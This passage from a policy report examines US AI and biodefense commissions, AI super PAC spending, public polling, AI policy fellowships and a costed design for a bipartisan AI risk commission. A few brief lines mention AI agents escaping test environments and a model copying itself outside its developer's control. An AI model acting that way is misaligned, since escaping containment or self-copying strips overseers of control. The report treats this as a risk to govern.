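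The rival network, Leading the Future, has the same structure. It wants lighter regulation and takes money from technology executives and investors. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the network gave $10 million each to two affiliates, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In Utah, Think Big spent $450,000 to help a former Democratic congressman. Two networks promoting opposite policies both pair the parties this way, so the pairing alone gives a legislator no reason to trust either network.

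Campaigning gives Carson and Stewart influence that a commission lacks, because a candidate may want their money or fear their ads. It also makes them less suitable as neutral advisers. A legislator whose opponent received $880,000 from one of their committees is unlikely to welcome a briefing from them on AI risk.

### The biodefense commission turns to AI

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense approached AI through its Apollo Program, a plan to develop technologies against pandemics. In *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021), the commission estimated that even the most ambitious version would cost about $10 billion a year and said the program would "effectively end the era of pandemic threats by 2030." The plan had fifteen technology priorities, such as vaccine candidates and better protective equipment. AI was the first addition to the list, according to HSToday.

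The Atlantic Council program for the June meeting that led to this change had four panels. On one, AI developers and evaluators would discuss how much AI systems might help someone make a biological weapon. On another, national security experts would discuss how AI changes the plans of hostile states, terrorists and lone attackers. An afternoon panel would cover defenses beyond checking orders for synthetic DNA. The last would cover computing hardware, cloud services and automated laboratory tools, and whether outside evaluators could see enough of the risks.

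These were good questions, but the five-page document that followed is thinner than the commission's usual work. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense defined "uplift" as the measurable increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm with help from AI. It warned that AI tools can redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial DNA screening misses them. It then called for investment in six areas:

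- disease surveillance and forecasting;
- diagnosis and the development of treatments;
- tools for tracing the source of an outbreak or attack;
- ways to mark and detect AI-generated genetic sequences;
- secure testing of AI models before deployment;
- better screening of DNA suppliers and automated laboratories.

The commission also pointed out that no federal rule requires developers to test for biological risks before releasing a model, but it did not ask Congress to pass one. It did not assign tasks to named officials, as it did in its *Blueprints*, or estimate costs.

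The evidence is also uneven. The commission gave no source for its claim that, in controlled trials, people with modest scientific training wrote much better plans for obtaining biological weapons with an advanced AI model. It cited OpenAI's product announcements for the claim that specialized biology models work faster and more cheaply than earlier methods. It also cited a paper that OpenAI published the day it took part in the meeting. OpenAI may be right, but the commission should have found an independent source.

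The commission treated AI throughout as a tool that people could use to attack or defend. It did not discuss AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. That is a reasonable limit for a biodefense body, and misuse is easier to explain to officials who already worry about terrorists. But the commission has not yet tested whether its members could convince both parties that losing control of AI is a credible risk.

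### What the bodies covered and where their people went

| Body | Leaders | Lifespan | Main concern | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | Schmidt, Work | 2018–21 | Defense and competition with China | Limited, mostly about military systems |
| Proposed National AI Commission (2023) | One co-chair from each party | About two years | Regulation | Not named |
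| House task force | Obernolte (R), Lieu (D) | 2024 | Many uses of AI | No chapter |
| Emerging biotechnology commission | Young (R), Rozo | 2022–26 | Competition with China | Outside its subject |
| Proposed Economy of the Future Commission | One co-chair from each party | About 13 months | Jobs and competitiveness | Outside its subject |
| AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Whitesides (D), Beyer (D), Moran (R) | Since November 2026 | Security risks of advanced AI | Named as a danger |
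| Biodefense commission | Ridge (R), Shalala (D) | Since 2014 | Biological threats, including misuse of AI | Not covered |

Loss of control became a stated priority only after AI agents had escaped their test environments. Congress wrote the 2018 mandate before ChatGPT existed, so it is unfair to expect much about loss of control in it, but the later omissions are harder to excuse. The parties have agreed more easily on competition with China because both already wanted to win it and neither had to accept new limits on American companies.

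There is little evidence that any of these bodies trained people for AI policy. In the best-known move from the 2018 commission, member Jason Matheny joined Biden's White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security, and later became president of RAND, a research organization. But he had already run the intelligence agencies' research office and founded a Georgetown University center on AI policy. Like Wainstein and Parker, he was an expert before he joined his commission.

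Bajraktari's move to Schmidt's private project kept the commission's knowledge in use, but outside government. The commission does not appear to have published where its other staff went. The biotechnology commission's staff are only now finishing their work. O'Brien, the biodefense commission's AI researcher, is still there.

The legislators have stayed involved longer. Obernolte, Lieu, Beyer, Rounds and Young have each worked on at least two of these efforts, and Eshoo moved from the 2023 bill to the biodefense commission. They already know the subject and one another, so they would be obvious recruits when they leave Congress.

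## Designing a standing AI risk commission that also trains experts

A private group could set up a standing commission on AI risk without waiting for Congress, as Kadlec and his colleagues did for biodefense in 2014. But the politics would be harder, because biodefense had supporters in both parties and few opponents, while AI is now an election issue that two well-funded campaign networks are fighting over.

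### Biodefense and AI compared

| Condition | Biodefense, 2014–15 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the threat is real | Broad among officials of both parties | Broad among voters, weaker in Congress |
| Organized opposition | Little, mainly White House reluctance to reorganize | A national campaign network |
| Industry money | From companies hoping to sell to the government | From companies the government might regulate |
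| Speed of change | Advice stayed usable for years | Advice can go out of date in months |
| Government customer for advice | Many agencies with budgets and duties | A small testing center and scattered offices |

Voters of the two parties are closer on AI than their politicians are. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults in which 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, with little difference between the parties. This agreement is encouraging for a commission on loss of control, the danger that earlier AI commissions mostly left out.

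AI regulation is also popular. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from a pollster popular with conservatives, also found that nearly two-thirds of voters supported regulation.

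The agreement weakens when pollsters ask how serious the danger is or what people would give up to reduce it. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarized a Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. A commission would probably find Republicans willing to discuss human control of AI but reluctant to slow AI development to preserve it.

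Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Congress had not reached a consensus by September. Electoral advantage could make one harder to reach, because a party that thinks it is winning on an issue has less reason to share it with a bipartisan commission, and Rasmussen gave Democrats a significant lead on AI. Labow's figures are more hopeful: 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 percent trusted Democrats more and 21 percent trusted Republicans more.

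Organized opposition is the biggest difference between biodefense and AI policy. Some White House staff resisted the biodefense panel's ideas, but nobody ran ads against senators who agreed with it. In the 2026 elections, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws.

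The money achieved less than its donors probably hoped. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI law. Bores lost his Democratic primary, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, but Democrats did well everywhere that year, so those defeats are weak evidence about AI. A legislator considering whether to sponsor a commission's proposal will still remember the $21.3 million spent on Bores's race.

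Industry funding would also pose a different risk for an AI commission. Vaccine makers gain when the government takes biological threats more seriously, so the main danger for the biodefense commission was that it would recommend too much spending. AI developers disagree with each other about policy. OpenAI's president and investors in the company funded Leading the Future, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the rival group Public First. Almost any recommendation on AI would help one side against the other, so a commission that took money from either would appear to favor that side.

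AI also changes faster than biodefense. The biodefense commission could repeat its 2015 advice on BioWatch in 2024 because the old detectors were still there. A new model might make an AI commission's description of the risks out of date before the report came out. AI systems already do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, treats this as urgent enough to need a special committee of both chambers.

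Finally, the biodefense panel could assign most of its action items to agencies that already had staff and money for biodefense. Baird points to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the start of a government capacity to evaluate AI risks. But the center belongs to an agency that develops standards and does not regulate, so an AI commission would often have to ask Congress to create an office to carry out its advice.

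Government offices want people who understand AI, at least when an outside funder pays their salaries, so the commission's training program would be easier to start than its advisory work.

### What existing fellowships do

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, places experts in AI, biotechnology and related fields in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years. Its fellows first take a part-time remote course on how the government works and how to write policy memos. Horizon then helps them look for a host. The host directs their work, and Horizon pays them.

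Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, and 35 more were due to start in 2026, according to its January job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Nearly all fellows find a host, and over 90 percent of alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). These figures are good, but they come from Horizon itself and do not show how many of the same people would have found policy jobs without it.

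TechCongress is older and works only with Congress. It had placed 140 technologists there by February 2026, according to QOSHE's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). For its 2026 class, TechCongress planned to recruit up to ten fellows for each party's offices. The placements listed in its *Where They're Serving* fall short of that target. Eight of the 15 fellows went to Democratic offices, six went to Republican ones, and one joined the House Appropriations Committee, with no party given. Still, publishing a target lets outsiders see when the program misses it, and Horizon's announcement for 2027 has no such target.

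Two of the 2026 fellows work on subjects including AI and the workforce for Warner and Rounds, the sponsors of the proposed Economy of the Future Commission. It is unclear whether either fellow helped with the bill, but a technologist in that position can influence legislation much sooner than an outside report can.

The programs pay quite different amounts. The table also includes the American Political Science Association's Congressional Fellowship as a comparison from outside the AI field (source: APSA's *Prospective Fellow Resources*).

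| Fellowship | Pay | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon, junior | $78,000 base salary | 6 months |
| Horizon, standard | $130,000 | 12 months, renewable |
| Horizon, senior | $190,000 or more | 12 months, renewable |
| TechCongress, early career | $73,500 a year, or $61,250 for the term | 10 months |
| TechCongress, senior | $96,750 | 12 months |
| APSA Congressional Fellowship | $66,000 for the term | 9.5 months |

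Horizon can pay more partly because Open Philanthropy, which started the fellowship, spent almost $3 million on its first class. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), the interviewer asked Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, about some AI experts' complaint that Open Philanthropy's network cared too much about long-term risks and too little about harms that AI was already causing. Zwetsloot replied that the funder had been "really hands-off," that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that it refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes.

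His answer addresses instructions from donors but not dependence on them. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million, about 99 percent of the money from the 2023 grants to Horizon listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Some of that may have been for later years. A program can also lean one way unintentionally if people who already worry about catastrophic AI risk are the most likely to hear about it and apply.

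TechCongress has stricter rules. It takes no corporate money, allows no funder to provide more than 20 percent of its budget and does not advocate on issues. Horizon has tried to widen its reach by running an AI policy careers workshop in August with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Harvard Career Services (2026) advertised the workshop, which had 42 participants the previous year.

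The biodefense commission's staff learn to write one document that both parties can accept. Neither program is designed to teach this, but an AI risk commission could add it to the training.

### A possible design

Of the main features in this design, only the paired chairs come directly from the biodefense commission. The AI commission's founders would have to add the others.

| Feature | Biodefense commission | AI commission |
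|---|---|---|
| Chairs | One from each party, with no published terms | One from each party, with three-year terms |
| Balance and dissent | No published rule | Equal party groups, published votes and signed dissents |
| Technical experts | Mostly advisers without signatures | Full commissioners who disclose their interests |
| Funding | One dominant funder, some industry money | No AI company money, no donor above 20 percent |
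| Training | A few interns and junior staff | Ten new fellows a year, five from each political side |
| Evaluation | Scorecards by its own staff | An outside reviewer |

The chairs would need to be respected in today's parties. For the Republican chair, that probably means someone who served under Trump or kept the trust of his supporters. Such a person could take AI risk seriously and remain in the party's mainstream. For example, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Before choosing chairs, the founders could privately ask current committee leaders in each party whose calls they would return.

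Politicians who still have standing in their party often hope to hold office again, so they may be less candid than Upton was about the administration's research cuts. Three-year terms would at least let the commission replace a chair who had lost that standing.

The commission could have 12 members: four Republicans, four Democrats and four technical experts. A recommendation would need eight votes, including at least two from each party. This would stop one party and the experts from outvoting the other party, without letting a single member block a report. Every report would include the vote on each recommendation and any signed dissents.

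The experts should come from several fields, such as machine learning, AI model testing, computer security and the regulation of other dangerous technologies. Each report would list their employers, shares, consulting work and research grants over the past five years, and nobody who owned shares in an AI developer could vote. That rule would bar some of the best-informed people in the field from voting, because AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in shares, but they could still testify.

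The technical commissioners would approve a shortlist, and each party's group would choose five fellows from it. Fellows would spend their first year on the commission's staff, where those chosen by opposite parties would draft sections of reports together. They would spend their second year in a congressional office or federal agency. When the commissioners rejected a draft, they would have to explain why so that the fellows could learn from the decision.

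### What it might cost

This illustrative budget assumes that the commission itself costs $2.3 million a year, about what the biodefense commission now receives from its main funder. It divides that sum in the same proportions as the biodefense panel's planned budget for 2016–17. Those proportions are ten years old and may not match what the panel spent. Each fellow receives Horizon's standard salary, plus $20,000 for benefits and professional development and $3,000 for moving to Washington.

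| Item | Basis | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Core staff | 49% of $2.3 million | $1,127,000 |
| Commissioners' fees | 17% | $391,000 |
| Communications | 16% | $368,000 |
| Policy support | 9% | $207,000 |
| Travel | 4% | $92,000 |
| Administration | 3% | $69,000 |
| Catering | 2% | $46,000 |
| 20 fellows | $150,000 each, plus relocation for ten | $3,030,000 |
| Two fellowship staff | $110,000 each | $220,000 |
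| Sponsor's fee and contingency | 10% of the items above | $555,000 |
| **Total** | | **$6,105,000** |

The staff budget would pay for seven people at an average of $161,000 each, including benefits. If the 12 commissioners shared the fees equally, each would receive about $32,600 a year, and the commission would publish the amount.

Ten fellows would start each year, and the first nine classes would finish by the end of year ten, giving the commission 90 alumni. If 90 percent went into policy jobs, as Horizon's alumni do, that would be 81 people, or about 40 from each political side. But some of the 81 would have gone into policy anyway. If half would have, the program would have added about 40 experts.

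The commission would cost about $58 million over the decade, with no new class of fellows in the final year. The fellowship would account for about $32 million of that, or roughly $800,000 for each additional expert. That is expensive for training, though the fellows would also do useful work for two years. The AI super PACs spent more than $58 million in one election cycle, and the money they spent for and against Bores would have funded the commission for about three and a half years.

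The commission could instead pay fellows TechCongress's senior stipend. Two years would then cost about $210,000 per fellow, including every allowance TechCongress offers, rather than $303,000. This would save over $8 million across the nine classes, but the lower pay might put off people with families or good offers from industry. The commission could also host Horizon's fellows, whose salaries Horizon would pay, but it would then depend indirectly on Horizon's main funder.

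Donors would also want to know whether their money was making a difference. When Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the biodefense panel in 2016, it planned to ask what congressional and White House staff thought of the panel, whether it could get meetings with the new administration, and whether any policies it had influenced improved biosecurity. An outside reviewer could put similar questions to aides from both parties every year. The reviewer could also track applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship, to replace the guess of one half with an estimate based on evidence.

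### Objections to the design

A balanced commission might settle questions of fact by compromise. Suppose its Republicans put the chance of a disaster at 2 percent and its Democrats at 20 percent. They could agree on 11 percent and all sign the report, but being in the middle would not make that number more accurate.

The commission could reduce this problem by separating findings from recommendations. The technical commissioners would write the findings, covering what AI systems can do, how they have failed in tests and how sure the experts are. The political commissioners could publish a disagreement with the findings but not edit them. They would have more say over recommendations, where compromise is legitimate because they involve weighing safety against speed, cost and competition with China. Politicians would still influence which questions the experts studied, so the separation would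 be incomplete.

Compromise does not guarantee support either. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of leading developers. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A new commission would be wise to leave state laws alone at first and begin with testing and incident reporting, where agreement is more likely.

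Critics could also say that former officials know too little about AI to judge it. The biodefense commission dealt with a similar weakness by sending Parker to testify with Wainstein. But AI experts disagree about basic questions, so politicians also need a way to decide which experts to believe. Each technical commissioner could publish yearly predictions, with probabilities, about what AI systems will be able to do, and the staff could report how they turned out. After a few years, the politicians could judge the experts by the accuracy of their predictions as well as by their credentials.

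Former officials can probably learn enough about AI to use that record. Zwetsloot recalled that when he was hiring for a Georgetown think tank in 2019, teaching policy people the basics of AI was often easier than taking a risk on technical people with no policy experience. He regretted how many technical people this shut out, and his fellowship was meant to help them. The commission would need both policy and technical people.

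The objection about funding is harder to answer. The obvious donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, because it already supports both the biodefense commission and work on AI risk. Moskovitz's donations to Democrats would give Republicans a partisan reason to distrust the commission. Some on the left would suspect the commission of distracting Congress from present harms such as discrimination and job losses. People who distrust AI companies might also object because Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

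The biodefense commission has worked with officials of both parties while relying on Coefficient Giving, so taking its money need not ruin an AI commission's credibility with either party. But the biodefense commission's donors were not financing opposite sides of an election fight over its subject. An AI commission should first find other donors, including at least one that conservatives know and trust, and only then accept money from Coefficient Giving. Under the 20 percent limit, no donor could give more than about $1.2 million a year toward the full budget, so the commission would need at least five. Opponents would still bring up Moskovitz. The limit would matter most if he withdrew his support or the commission had to return his money, because the commission could continue without it.

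Five large donors may be hard to find, as Horizon's dependence on Good Ventures suggests. If so, the founders should begin with fewer fellows and keep the limit on each donor's share. Without any fellows, the commission would cost about $2.5 million a year, and each donor could give up to about $500,000.

Reports could also be out of date by the time they appear. Schmidt's commission took more than two years to produce its final report, while the Markle task force that Baird cites produced its first plan in six months. The biodefense commission's AI paper took less than five weeks, but that speed left it thin.

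A standing body could keep a short public list of recommendations instead of putting everything in one large report. It could review the list every three months and withdraw any that no longer made sense. To keep its recommendations useful after today's models are obsolete, it could also specify actions that certain events would trigger, much as Panjabi has suggested for biological misuse of AI. For example, a developer would have to tell the government within a day if a model copied itself to a computer outside the developer's control.

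The joint select committee that the Center for American Progress wants might act even faster, because its members could turn evidence directly into bills. It would also need staff who understand AI and can work with both parties, and the commission's second-year fellows would be good candidates.
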